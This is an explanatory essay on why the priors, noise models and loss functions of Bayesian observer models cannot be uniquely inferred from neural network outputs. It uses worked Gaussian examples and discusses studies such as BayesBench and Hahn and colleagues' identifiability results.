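# Why priors, noise models and loss functions cannot be read uniquely from a neural network's outputs

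## What a prior, a noise model and a loss function are, and when outputs can reveal them

A Bayesian observer model describes an agent that must answer a question about something it cannot observe directly. The model has three main parts. The prior gives the probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible states of the world before it sees any evidence. The noise model, also called the likelihood, gives the probability of each piece of evidence under each state. The loss function measures how bad each answer is in each state. Psychologists developed such models to explain human perception, and researchers now fit them to neural networks, particularly language models, to try to infer a network's prior and how much weight it gives to evidence.

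Different combinations of prior, noise model and loss function can predict exactly the same answers. When they do, even a perfect fit doesn't determine which combination, if any, the network uses.

### From a blurred line to an answer

Suppose a network receives a blurred image of a line and has to report the line's length in pixels. *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception* (Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar, 2014) divides such tasks into four stages: sensation, perception, decision and response.

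In the sensation stage, the true length s produces an internal reading x, a number representing what the network has extracted from the image about length. For a given s, the readings vary around s with distribution p(x | s). Let this distribution be normal with mean s and standard deviation σ = 10 pixels.

In the perception stage the reading meets the prior q(s). Let the prior be normal too, with mean μ₀ = 100 pixels and standard deviation σ₀ = 20. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the probabilities after the evidence:

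q(s | x) ∝ q(x | s) · q(s)

We write p for the task's true distributions and q for those the observer assumes. The observer's noise model q(x | s) may differ from the real scatter p(x | s). For example, the observer may treat its readings as more reliable than they are. Many fitted models assume the two are equal. If they are equal here, the posterior is normal with mean w·x + (1 − w)·μ₀, where w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²) = 400/500 = 0.8. A reading of 140 pixels then gives a posterior with a mean of 132 pixels and a standard deviation of about 8.9.

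A posterior is not yet an answer. The decision stage needs a loss function L(a, s), the cost of answering a when the length is s, and the standard observer picks the answer with the smallest expected cost:

a*(x) = argmin over a of ∫ L(a, s) q(s | x) ds

The textbook chapter *Statistical Decision Theory* works out the common cases. Squared error leads to the posterior mean and absolute error to the posterior median, which in this example are both 132. If the loss is α for each pixel of underestimation and β for each pixel of overestimation, the best answer is the point with a fraction α/(α + β) of the posterior below it. When α is three times β, that point is the 75th percentile, so the answer rises to about 138 even though the posterior is the same. The step from posterior to output is called a decision rule. Minimising expected loss is one such rule, and another is to draw a value at random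 from the posterior, which uses no loss function.

Finally, the response stage adds whatever noise arises between the chosen estimate and the recorded output r. The full model, with θ standing for all its ingredients together, predicts a distribution of outputs for each true length:

P(r | s; θ) = ∫ p(r | a*(x)) p(x | s) dx

If the loss function is squared error and the response noise has a standard deviation of 6 pixels, then over many images of 140-pixel lines the estimates have a standard deviation of 8 pixels and the outputs have one of 10, both around a mean of 132. The researcher observes only the distribution of outputs, not the readings, the prior or the loss function.

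### Running the model backwards

*Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) gives the name "inverse Bayesian decision theoretic problem" to the researcher's task of finding a subject's prior beliefs and loss function from the subject's behaviour in response to known inputs. The subject infers the state of the world with a perceptual model, which consists of the prior and the likelihood. The experimenter infers the subject's ingredients with a response model, which contains the perceptual model and adds the mapping from posterior to behaviour. In practice, the experimenter proposes values for the ingredients, computes the posterior that such a subject would hold on each trial and the answer that would follow, and then calculates how probable the recorded responses are under those values. The fit also depends on the experimenter's own priors over the ingredients.

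Daunizeau and colleagues hold that this problem always has a solution but never a unique one. To support the claim that a solution always exists, they cite the complete class theorem, which they read as showing that any observed behaviour can be explained by some pair of prior and loss function. The theorem, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, is narrower than that. *Statistical Decision Theory* states it for a given loss function and for finitely many states and observations. Call a complete map from observations to answers a policy. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Under the theorem, a policy is admissible if and only if it minimises expected loss under some prior that gives every state a positive probability. A network may well follow an inadmissible policy, and then no such prior makes that policy optimal under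 the given loss function. If the loss function can vary too, the broader claim is true but trivial, because every policy is optimal under a loss function that assigns the same loss to every answer.

We therefore learn almost nothing about a network from the fact that some Bayesian observer fits it. Daunizeau and colleagues accept that, similarly, experiments on people might be unable to refute the hypothesis that the brain acts as a Bayesian observer. They aim more modestly to find "effective" priors that predict behaviour well in a given context. They argue that the problem can become solvable once the researcher assumes a specific form for the prior and loss function and estimates only their parameters.

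Even then, much depends on the experiment. In their toy example, a subject estimates the mean of a signal from noisy samples and pays for each sample. The experimenter wants to recover both the cost of sampling and the precision of the subject's prior (how tightly it clusters around zero). A precise prior pulls estimates towards zero. The size of the pull reveals the precision, but only if the signal is far from zero. For a signal near zero, precise and imprecise priors yield almost the same estimate, so they advise using strong signals.

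*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to the signal detection theory of the 1960s, which estimated a person's sensory uncertainty and their criterion for responding. That criterion already combined prior beliefs and costs in one number. Later versions include cognitive tomography, inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control. Researchers developed them because people do not reliably adopt the prior and costs that an experimenter builds into a task. The paper also notes that researchers usually assume normal distributions and quadratic costs because the calculations are otherwise intractable. An assumption made for convenience may therefore determine which prior the fit produces.

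The same approach suits language models, since many of them are available only as black boxes. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, gave nine of them a task similar to the blurred-line task. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) fits the same observer model to people and language models in a game where the player samples four cues, sees red or green each time and must then name the biased cue. The observer model allows for departures from the ideal, such as imperfect use of evidence and systematic preferences among the options. This work also has a practical motive, because evaluators already presuppose beliefs when they define and measure deception, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*.

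### What unlimited data can and cannot do

A person in a perception experiment gives hundreds or thousands of answers, while a network can give as many as the budget allows. Sometimes the researcher can read the network's output probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend one of three flights and recorded the probability that each model gave to the tokens "1", "2" and "3". Where only finished answers are available, repeated queries work nearly as well, and 10,000 of them are enough to estimate a true probability of 0.30 to within about one percentage point. The model and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, have to stay the same throughout the experiment. Ma and colleagues warn that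 vendors may update their models without notice.

The noise also has a different source than in people, who may read the same picture differently on two viewings because their neurons are noisy. A network normally reaches the same internal state each time it processes the same image file, so its p(x | s) mostly describes the spread across different images of equally long lines, which vary in position, angle and grain. The experimenter can generate an unlimited number of these images.

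All this reduces the error in the estimate of P(r | s), but no amount of the same kind of data can distinguish two observer models that predict the same P(r | s) in every condition. Such models are observationally equivalent.

An observer model θ is identifiable in a given experiment if no other model under consideration yields the same distribution of outputs for every input in that experiment. A single ingredient, such as the prior, is identifiable if all the models that yield those outputs share it, so it can be identifiable even when the whole model is not. Both definitions depend on the inputs used and the class of models allowed. Enlarging the class can therefore make an identifiable model or ingredient unidentifiable, while adding a condition to the experiment can do the reverse.

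Statisticians also use "identified" more loosely. The blog post *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014) says that, in the broadest sense, a Bayesian model is identified whenever its posterior distribution is proper, meaning that it sums to one. By that standard, a researcher who puts sensible priors on every parameter has no identification problem. But if two values of a parameter fit the outputs equally well, any preference for one of them comes from the researcher's priors and not from the network, so claims about the network's beliefs require the stricter sense.

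### Three ways to fail

The worst failure occurs when different combinations of prior, likelihood and loss produce exactly the same outputs. Acerbi and colleagues point out that the formula for the best answer contains the three only as a product. If they are multiplied by functions φ₁(s), φ₂(s) and φ₃(s) whose product is constant, the best answer for any given reading doesn't change. In the running example, one could double the prior on all lines above 120 pixels (and rescale it to sum to one) while halving the loss for every error on those lines, and every output would stay the same. More trials of the same kind can't resolve this, so the researcher needs either a different kind of experiment or a justified restriction on the ingredients, such as a loss function fixed by known payoffs.

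The predictions of two models can differ by an amount that vanishes as some quantity approaches a limit. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, prove a result of this kind for certain pairings of prior and loss function as the sensory noise becomes small. At any actual noise level the predictions may still differ slightly, so the theorem does not rule out telling the models apart, but doing so depends on detecting those small differences.

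This shades into near-equivalence, where the models do differ and the difference is too slight for the available data. Acerbi and colleagues give a way to calculate it. If θ* generates the data and θ is a rival, the expected advantage of θ* in log likelihood after N trials is

N · Σᵢ Pᵢ · KL( P(r | sᵢ; θ*) ‖ P(r | sᵢ; θ) )

where Pᵢ is the share of trials with input sᵢ and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. Suppose the average divergence is 0.0005. After 1,000 trials the expected advantage is 0.5, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 to 1, which is hardly evidence. After 10,000 trials it is 5, or roughly 150 to 1.

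Such numbers are practical with networks, so near-equivalence should be the easiest of the failures to fix, but the formula assumes that one of the candidate models is true. A real network will match none of them exactly, and a difference this small could just as easily come from a slightly wrong assumption about the shape of the response noise as from the ingredient being tested.

Improving an experiment's design often helps more than adding trials. Acerbi and colleagues simulated observers who reproduce time intervals, then tried to recover the priors they had used. With 500 trials in each of two conditions, the recovered prior tended to be too narrow, because the model could trade sensory noise for motor noise while still fitting the data almost as well. Putting all 1,000 trials into one condition helped only slightly, but fixing the motor noise at a separately measured value removed most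 of the problem. In a second simulated task, on speed perception, they recovered the prior fairly well without that step. Hahn and colleagues also found that even 40,000 simulated trials at a single noise level were not always enough to identify the loss function.

### Behaving as if, and representing

If the fit succeeds and the prior is identifiable, two different claims could follow. The weaker claim is that the network gives the same outputs as an agent with this prior. The stronger claim is that something inside the network encodes the prior and that the outputs depend on it. In the running example, a network that multiplies each reading by 0.8 and adds 20 would produce exactly the Bayesian observer's estimates, with no distribution over lengths anywhere inside it.

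Acerbi and colleagues describe the stronger claim as treating the theory as a process model, in which priors, likelihoods and loss functions have separate representations that different tasks share, which can be tested. If the network uses one stored prior over lengths in every task, that prior should also govern whether the network says that a line is longer than 110 pixels and which bets it accepts about this. A prior fitted only to length reports need not apply to those other tasks.

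Smolin and Wilder tested the as-if claim about beliefs on 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They gave each language model 16 questions about every case. Some called for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For each case they inferred a single number between 0 and 1 from some of the answers, interpreted it as the model's credence, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly in about 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

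They observe that a single real number can encode arbitrary behaviour if the mapping from number to answer is flexible enough, so they restricted the mapping, requiring, for instance, that the probability of choosing an action rise or fall steadily with the credence. These restrictions make the success informative. It still supports only the as-if claim, in keeping with the interpretationist view in philosophy, on which having beliefs just is being predictable in this way. The credence is also the one the model reaches after reading the case, and the single number doesn't show how much of it comes from a prior and how much from the evidence.

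Tsvilodub and colleagues tested the two claims separately. In their flight task, the right recommendation depends on a user's hidden preferences, which the assistant must infer from earlier choices. They compared two versions of one language model, one fine-tuned on an ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations and the other on the users' true choices. They first measured how often each version agreed with the ideal assistant. The Bayes-trained version agreed 84 per cent of the time and the other 69 per cent, where chance would give 33 per cent. They then looked for the assistant's beliefs in the model's activations, altered them to see whether the recommendations changed, and checked whether the step from belief to recommendation followed expected utility.

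The Bayes-trained version passed the first two tests and partly passed the later ones. The other version's activations carried more information about the users' preferences than its recommendations used, so a researcher with only the outputs would have underestimated what that network represented. Inferring representation from behaviour can therefore fail in two ways. A network may match a Bayesian observer without containing a prior, or it may encode better estimates than its outputs show.

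## How a stronger prior and a noisier reading produce the same estimates

A narrow prior pulls a network's estimates towards the prior mean, and so does a noisy reading. If a network underestimates long lines and overestimates short ones, either could be the cause. If the prior becomes broader and the readings become noisier in the same proportion, the average estimates do not change. With normal distributions, short algebra shows how far this trade-off extends and when it fails.

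### One noise level

In the blurred-line task the readings centre on the true length s, so the average output for lines of that length is

E[r | s] = w·s + (1 − w)·μ₀, where w = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²)

The average outputs form a straight line when plotted against the true lengths. Its slope is w, and its intercept divided by 1 − w is the prior mean. The line depends on the prior variance σ₀² and the reading variance σ² only through their ratio. A slope of 0.8 means that the prior variance is four times the reading variance, whether they are 4 and 1 or 4,000 and 1,000. A network that isn't a Bayesian observer can also produce the same averages. For example, a network that reports the exact length four times out of five, and otherwise answers "100", produces the same line as the observer with w = 0.8 and a prior mean of 100.

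The spread of the outputs tells us more. For a given length, the estimates have variance w²σ². Since 1 − w equals σ²/(σ₀² + σ²), this is the same as σ₀²·w(1 − w). Adding a response variance σᵣ² gives the total variance of the outputs:

V = σ₀²·w(1 − w) + σᵣ²

Without response noise, V and w would together determine the prior variance. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, used this kind of information from five human subjects, who saw pairs of moving patterns at different contrasts and chose the faster one. Low-contrast patterns tend to look slower, but the size of this bias depends on both the prior and the likelihood, so the bias alone could not determine both. Stocker and Simoncelli could separate them by also using the trial-to-trial variability of the choices, because their model attributed all of it to noisy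 measurements. The priors they recovered favoured low speeds and had much heavier tails than a normal distribution.

Once the model allows for response noise, the ambiguity returns. If we measure length in tens of pixels, the observer described earlier has a prior variance of 4 and a reading variance of 1. If its response variance is 2.50, its total variance is V = 4 × 0.16 + 2.50 = 3.14. A second observer has a prior variance of 16, a reading variance of 4 and a response variance of 0.58. Its weight is also 0.8, and its total variance is 16 × 0.16 + 0.58 = 3.14. If the two observers have the same prior mean, they produce the same normal distribution of outputs for every line, so they are observationally equivalent.

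Infinitely many other observers fit the outputs equally well. The outputs do limit the prior variance to at most 3.14/0.16, or about 19.6, because the variance of the response noise can't be negative. A researcher who assumed no response noise would infer exactly this value, which is wrong for both observers.

Straub and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tested their fitting method on simulated subjects. Their model places the prior, the readings and the responses on a logarithmic scale, where the algebra is much the same. The simulated behaviour determined only the ratio of prior uncertainty to sensory uncertainty, and the estimates of the two were strongly correlated. Setting either one to its true value made the estimate of the other considerably more accurate. It also slightly improved the estimate of response noise, as expected from the formula for V. They therefore held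 the sensory noise at its true value in their main test, which used 60 simulated trials. They liken this to measuring a person's sensory noise in a separate experiment beforehand.

### Adding a noisier condition

Suppose the researcher now blurs the images further, until the slope falls to 0.5. At that slope, the reading variance has risen to equal the prior variance, which is 4 for the first observer and 16 for the second.

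| Observer and condition | Prior variance | Reading variance | Response variance | w | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, less blur | 4 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.8 | 3.14 |
| Second, less blur | 16 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 3.14 |
| First, more blur | 4 | 4 | 2.50 | 0.5 | 3.50 |
| Second, more blur | 16 | 16 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 4.58 |

The tie is broken. The researcher doesn't need to know how much noise the blur added, because the slope gives the new weight. Subtracting one total from the other removes the response variance and leaves

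σ₀² = (V₁ − V₂) / [w₁(1 − w₁) − w₂(1 − w₂)]

The prior variance is −0.36/−0.09 = 4 for the first observer and −1.44/−0.09 = 16 for the second. Estimating it takes a lot of data, since the calculation divides one small difference by another. Even if the weights are known precisely, the standard error for the first observer's prior variance is about 2.3 with 1,000 outputs in each condition and about 0.7 with 10,000.

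The method fails if the two weights sum to 1, because w(1 − w) is then the same in both conditions. If the extra blur had lowered the weight from 0.8 to 0.2, both observers would again have had a total variance of 3.14. A third blur level would avoid this failure.

The method also assumes that the prior and the response noise stay fixed while the reading noise changes. If the extra blur raised the first observer's response variance from 2.50 to 3.58, its total variance would be 4.58 and the researcher would infer a prior variance of 16. A network could easily do this by spreading its answers more widely whenever an image looks degraded. It might also have a different prior for blurry images than for sharp ones.

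The formula also assumes that the observer's noise model matches the real scatter of its readings. Suppose a third observer has a prior variance of 16 and a response variance of 2.50. Its readings have variances of 1 and 4 in the two conditions, but it treats them as having variances of 4 and 16. Its weights are then 0.8 and 0.5 and its totals are 3.14 and 3.50, the same as the first observer's, so the two-level method would return a prior variance of 4 instead of the true 16.

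The same design can also separate a low prior mean from an effort cost. Straub and colleagues simulated subjects whose responses fell short either because their prior mean was low or because larger responses took more effort. They recovered both the prior mean and the effort cost with good precision from 45 trials at each of two noise levels. The estimates were less certain and more strongly correlated when all 90 trials used a single level. Two levels help because the prior's pull grows with the noise, while the effort cost in their model shrinks every response by the same factor at both levels. *Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Cognition* examines more generally how far behaviour can reveal the prior, the likelihood and the loss function together.

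With a network, researchers can also distinguish the two explanations more directly. If they submit the same image file many times, the reading stays fixed, so any spread in the outputs is response noise. Suppose this spread has a variance of 2.50, while the outputs for different images of equally long lines have a total variance of 3.14. Then the prior variance is (3.14 − 2.50)/0.16 = 4. This calculation needs only one blur level, but it still assumes that the noise level implicit in the network's estimates matches its actual reading noise. It also assumes that the randomness in the network's answers, which depends partly on the sampling temperature, is unrelated to its uncertainty about the length.

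### What BayesBench fits

BayesBench, a benchmark that Ma and colleagues published in December 2025, is the largest application of these observer models to language models. It has four tasks: locating a marker on a line, estimating the ratio of two line lengths, estimating the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and judging how long a conversation lasted from its transcript. The first three are presented as text, images, or both. Each task has three sessions with different but overlapping ranges of values, and each trial includes a rolling record of earlier stimuli and the model's own answers. The nine models, which include GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick, had to answer with a number and no written reasoning.

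Ma and colleagues fitted three main types of observer. The linear observer's estimate is w·x + b, where x is the true stimulus. The static Bayesian observer takes a weighted average of the stimulus and a fixed prior mean. The third is a Kalman filter, which updates its estimate after every trial, so earlier stimuli affect later answers. All three add response noise whose variance is also fitted.

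A linear observer can match any average estimate that the static Bayesian observer predicts. For any slope w between 0 and 1 and intercept b, setting the prior mean to b/(1 − w) turns the linear observer into a static Bayesian observer with the same predictions. The spread of the estimates doesn't distinguish them either, because the fitted models apply the weight to the true stimulus rather than a noisy reading of it, and use one free variance to account for all the scatter. This discards the w(1 − w) term, which could have revealed the prior variance.

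The Kalman filter makes different predictions because its estimates depend on the order of the trials. But those estimates don't uniquely determine its variances either. Multiplying the variances of its initial uncertainty, measurement noise and assumed drift by four leaves every weight unchanged. Once the weights settle, the filter mixes the current stimulus with its previous estimate in fixed proportions, as could a smoothing rule that doesn't use probabilities.

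The benchmark measures "Bayesian evidence" by comparing the best-fitting Bayesian variant with the best linear one, penalising extra parameters. Since the static observer can't outperform the linear one, a clear Bayesian advantage has to come mainly from the Kalman filter. Such an advantage is evidence that earlier trials influence later answers, but only weak evidence that the network represents a prior.

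With that caveat, more accurate models generally showed stronger Bayesian evidence, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite an exception, and the evidence was consistently stronger for images than for text. When the prompt gave a numerical range for past observations, the evidence for trial-by-trial updating fell sharply. A deliberately misleading range increased the errors, so the models do use this kind of information.

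The models differed in how well they combined text with images. On the path task, GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with text alone, with an error about a twentieth of its error with images. An ideal combination of the two would have nearly ignored the image, yet the image still affected its answers. Llama-4 Maverick did better than the standard reliability-weighted average. A flexible nonlinear model predicted its combined answers better than any weighted average did, so a fitted weight may poorly describe how it combined the two.

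### Testing the direction of change

Ma and colleagues test whether the weight on the prior moves in the right direction when conditions change, rather than relying on how well any one observer fits, and summarise the results in a Bayesian Consistency Score. The score uses five manipulations. Two change the prompt, one by telling the model that the data are noisy and that it should behave like a Bayesian observer, the other by giving the range of the last ten values. Two more blur the images, one by a constant amount and one increasingly over the session. The last lengthens the record of earlier trials to 20. Each should increase the prior's share of the estimate, 1 − w.

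A manipulation scores +1 if the fitted share rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. It scores 0 if the share ends up above 0.9, because the stimulus then has almost no effect on the model's estimates. The total over three tasks can range from −15 to +15. The published task scores add up to 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini, 10.9 for Llama-4 Maverick and 0.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Changes are more informative than a single fit, but the score is lenient. It counts no change as a success, so a network whose fitted weight never moved would get a perfect 15. In practice, random error in the fits would usually push the weight slightly up or down, but a very accurate model could have a prior share of zero both before and after a manipulation, and that would count in its favour. The score also ignores the size of the change. If blur quadruples the reading variance, a Bayesian observer's weight should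 drop from 0.8 to 0.5, but a drop to 0.79 would earn the same point. Ma and colleagues argue that the size depends on how accurately each model perceives the stimulus, so they use only the sign.

More seriously, a manipulation may change several ingredients at once. Ma and colleagues treat the prompt about noise as strengthening the prior, but on a plain reading it makes the model treat the stimulus as less reliable, and a model could also be following the instruction to rely more on prior information. Stating a range can shift the prior's mean as well as narrow the prior. Blur may make lines look longer, or trigger a tendency to answer near the middle of the range. All of these can raise the prior's fitted share, so we can't tell them apart by the direction in which it changes.

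Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, set a harder test by predicting the size of the change. They gave four models a question with a passage and an image that supported different answers, then degraded the passage by replacing words at random and the image by blurring it. They measured each model's prior preference by asking the question with neither source present. The evidence from each source was the change in log-odds when they added that source alone. Their observer model then predicts the log-odds with both sources present:

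combined log-odds = prior + β_T · (text evidence) + β_V · (image evidence)

They fitted the two weights, β_T and β_V, using only conditions in which at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict held-out examples in which both were degraded. The predictions explained 80 to 86 per cent of the variance for three of the models and 69 per cent for the fourth. Always following the more confident source explained only 45 to 61 per cent.

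Measuring the prior separately removes one of the unknowns, but it assumes that the preference measured by asking a model about a missing picture also applies when a picture is present. Letting the prior's weight vary barely improved the predictions. This result fits that assumption, but it would also occur if the prior made little difference in these examples.

### What noise means when the text is exact

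With blurred images, "sensory noise" can refer to the variation between pictures. If the prompt instead states that the line is 140 pixels long, the readings don't vary. If the network also treated that number as exact, w would be 1 and the prior would have no effect.

Estimates can still drift towards the middle when the input is exact. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small language models on rough estimation questions that had not been degraded, and every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. A researcher could describe the models' incomplete knowledge of the answers as a noisy reading, but the variance of that noise would then measure gaps in what they had learned. The drift was only a minor part of the error that the models shared.

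Differences between prompts can look like noise too. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, asked models which of two quantities was larger, using pairs such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed a difference of about 20 per cent to choose reliably, which is within the human range. Researchers usually take such a threshold in people as a sign of internal noise. But the model always gave its most probable answer, so it would answer the same question the same way every time, and its errors must have come from differences between the questions.

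One could therefore define the reading noise as the variation across different wordings of the same quantity. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, measured roughly this in three language models by placing 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences each and recording how much the internal representation of each number varied. The variation shrank slightly as the numbers grew, in all 16 layers chosen for the main analysis, whereas in people and animals the noise grows roughly in proportion to the magnitude. The representations of numbers that are common in text, which are mostly small, varied more. Cacioli describes the variation as a proxy for random noise and not a direct measure of it, and with only five sentences per number, the individual estimates are imprecise.

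If the result holds more widely, observer models that assume the human noise pattern, such as the logarithmic model of Straub and colleagues, would be misspecified for networks, and that error could distort the fitted prior. The spread also depends on which sentences the experimenter picks, so a more varied set would probably increase the "noise" without any change to the network.

A network can also discount an exact statement because the source might be wrong. Its noise model then has a positive variance even though its readings don't vary. The total variance of the outputs is just the response variance, and adding a second noise level doesn't separate the prior from the noise model. For example, an observer with a prior variance of 4 that assumes report variances of 1 and 4 at the two levels gives the same outputs as one with a prior variance of 16 that assumes 4 and 16.

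The experimenter can try to supply the missing number by stating the measurement error in the prompt. If the stated error has a standard deviation of 10 pixels and the slope is 0.8, then the prior's standard deviation is 20 pixels, provided the network uses the stated error. If the network instead weights the measurement as though the error's standard deviation were 20 pixels, the same slope implies that the prior's standard deviation is 40 pixels.

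## How the wrong loss function changes the inferred prior

In the blurred-line task, squared error and absolute error both gave an answer of 132 pixels, because the posterior was symmetric and so its mean and median were the same. The symmetry depended on the readings being equally noisy at every length. If a network's readings are noisier for long lines than for short ones, its posterior becomes asymmetric and different loss functions give different answers. A researcher who assumes the wrong loss function will then infer the wrong prior, and the resulting model may fit the network's outputs as well as the correct one.

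In a September 2026 paper, Hahn and colleagues calculate the size of this error. They also prove that data from two noise levels usually remove the ambiguity, and describe an exceptional set of models for which this doesn't work.

### Precision that varies with the stimulus

Their observer turns a stimulus s into a reading m = F(s) + noise, where F is a smooth function and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. Where F is steep, a small change in the stimulus moves the reading a long way, so the observer can tell neighbouring values apart. The Fisher information J measures this precision:

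J(s) = F′(s)² / σ²

The quantity 1/√J is the noise in the reading converted back into pixels. The original task had 10 pixels of noise for every line, so J was always 0.01. If the noise is instead 5 per cent of the line's length, it is 5 pixels for a 100-pixel line and 10 pixels for a 200-pixel line, so J falls from 0.04 to 0.01.

Hahn and colleagues use the L_p family of loss functions, in which answering a when the true value is s gives a loss of |a − s|^p. An exponent of 1 gives absolute error and 2 gives squared error. Higher exponents penalise large errors more heavily relative to small ones. As p approaches 0, every error gives the same loss, and the best answer is the peak of the posterior, the maximum-a-posteriori (MAP) estimate.

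A researcher can recover J without knowing the prior or the loss function, because they change the estimate that goes with each reading but not the order of the estimates. The researcher takes two sets of images whose lines differ in length by h pixels and counts how often the network gives the longer line the larger estimate. When h is zero, this happens half the time. Hahn and colleagues prove that, with small noise and no response noise, J equals 4π times the square of the rate at which this probability rises with h. If J is 0.01, a difference of 2 pixels raises the probability to about 55.6 per cent.

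Another way to recover J is to fit the whole observer model to the estimates. Hahn and colleagues did this with data from de Gardelle and colleagues, who had asked people to reproduce the orientation of a striped pattern after seeing it for between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds. Hahn and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of the five exposure times. People were most precise near horizontal and vertical. After rescaling, the five curves of √J largely agreed. Their average also had much the same shape as the reciprocal of the discrimination thresholds from a separate experiment, as expected, since a lower threshold means higher precision.

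### Five priors from the same estimates

When the noise is small and the loss is squared error, the observer's average error at s is

bias(s) = (1/J)·(log prior)′ + (1/J)′

where the prime marks the slope with respect to s. The first term is the familiar pull towards more probable values, which is stronger where the readings are less precise. The second term has nothing to do with the prior. It arises because the posterior has a longer tail on the side where the readings are less precise, and the mean lies towards that tail.

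If the noise is 5 per cent of the length and the prior is flat, the first term is zero. The second term gives an average overestimate of 0.5 pixels for a 100-pixel line and 1 pixel for a 200-pixel line.

For other exponents p, the second term is multiplied by (p + 2)/4, which follows from the formula for confounded priors below. A higher exponent moves the answer further into the long tail, because the largest errors could occur there. The MAP estimate needs an exponent of −1 in this formula, not 0. In a slightly skewed distribution, the peak is about twice as far from the median as the mean is, and on the opposite side. Exponent 2 gives the mean and exponent 1 gives the median, so the peak corresponds to an exponent two lower than the median's.

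Now suppose that a researcher sees the 0.5-pixel overestimate at 100 pixels and assumes p = 8. The second term should then be 1.25 pixels, so the prior has to contribute −0.75 pixels to fit the data, and the researcher infers that the network's prior favors short lines. If the researcher instead assumes the MAP estimate, the second term should be only 0.125 pixels, so the prior has to contribute 0.375 pixels, and the researcher infers that the prior favors long lines.

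Hahn and colleagues give the general relationship. If a prior and the exponent p₁ explain the data, then any other exponent p₂ explains them equally well when paired with

prior₂(s) ∝ prior₁(s) · J(s)^((p₂ − p₁)/4)

In the example, J is four times as high at 100 pixels as at 200, the true prior is flat, and the true loss is squared error. The inferred prior depends on the assumed loss as follows.

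| Assumed loss | Exponent in the formula | Inferred prior at 100 pixels, relative to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| MAP | −1 | 0.35 |
| Absolute error | 1 | 0.71 |
| Squared error (true) | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth power | 4 | 2 |
| Eighth power | 8 | 8 |

The same outputs could therefore support either the claim that the network expects 100-pixel lines eight times as often as 200-pixel lines or the claim that it expects them only about a third as often.

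Hahn and colleagues confirmed the pattern on 10,000 simulated orientation judgements from an observer with squared-error loss. Fits that assumed a different exponent still recovered J correctly, but they distorted the prior as the formula predicts. The inferred prior was too low at horizontal and vertical when the fit assumed MAP, and too high there when it assumed an exponent of 4 or 8. The likelihood of held-out data did not identify the true exponent.

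This confound differs from the exact trade-off that Acerbi and colleagues described, in which doubling the prior on long lines could be offset by halving the loss for every error on them. An L_p loss depends only on the size of the error, so it rules out that kind of compensation. This restriction is reasonable for many tasks, but it still leaves the prior undetermined.

If J is the same everywhere, the formula gives the same prior for every exponent, although the exponent itself may remain unknown. Small variations in J have little effect on the inferred prior. If J varies by at most 10 per cent over the range tested, switching from MAP to p = 8 changes the ratio of the inferred prior at any two values by at most about 24 per cent. It therefore makes sense to measure J first and, if it varies a lot, to report the prior under several exponents.

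Hahn and colleagues prove that if the researcher knows the loss function, one small noise level is enough to recover both J and the prior, with an error that shrinks in proportion to σ². In their simulations, 1,000 trials were enough to recover the basic shape of the prior. Large noise blurred the prior's details even with the correct loss function, so an experiment should include some clear stimuli.

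### Why a second noise level usually helps

With one noise level, the researcher adjusts one curve, the prior, to fit one other curve, the bias at each stimulus value. For almost any exponent in the loss function, some prior will fit. With two noise levels, the same prior has to fit two bias curves.

This helps only because the small-noise formula is approximate. Both of its terms are proportional to σ², so if it were exact, two observers with the same bias at one noise level would have the same bias at the other. But the formula omits smaller terms that grow as σ⁴, and these usually differ between the two observers. Raising the noise makes the difference easier to detect.

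Hahn and colleagues prove that, for all models outside the exceptional set, a researcher with unlimited data at two small, distinct noise levels can recover the exponent exactly. The researcher can also recover the prior and the encoding with an error proportional to the larger noise variance, and does not need to know either noise level in advance. The result also holds with symmetric response noise and a constant rate of random guesses. It assumes that more noise lowers the precision by the same factor at every stimulus value, though some of their simulations succeeded without this assumption.

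To test how much this matters with limited data, they simulated between 2,000 and 40,000 trials, divided among one, two or four noise levels. Using four levels instead of one often helped more than doubling the number of trials. Two levels worked best when one was low and the other high. A single intermediate level was sometimes enough to identify a low exponent, presumably because the small-noise approximation had already started to fail.

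The human orientation data showed the same benefit. With 2,000 trials from one exposure time, the log-likelihoods of the best and worst exponents generally differed by less than 5. With the same number of trials split between two exposure times, the difference exceeded 20 for some pairs of exposure times, mainly those with very different precision. A difference of 5 is strong evidence only if one of the candidate models is exactly true. It also separates the best exponent from the worst, so neighbouring exponents would differ by even less.

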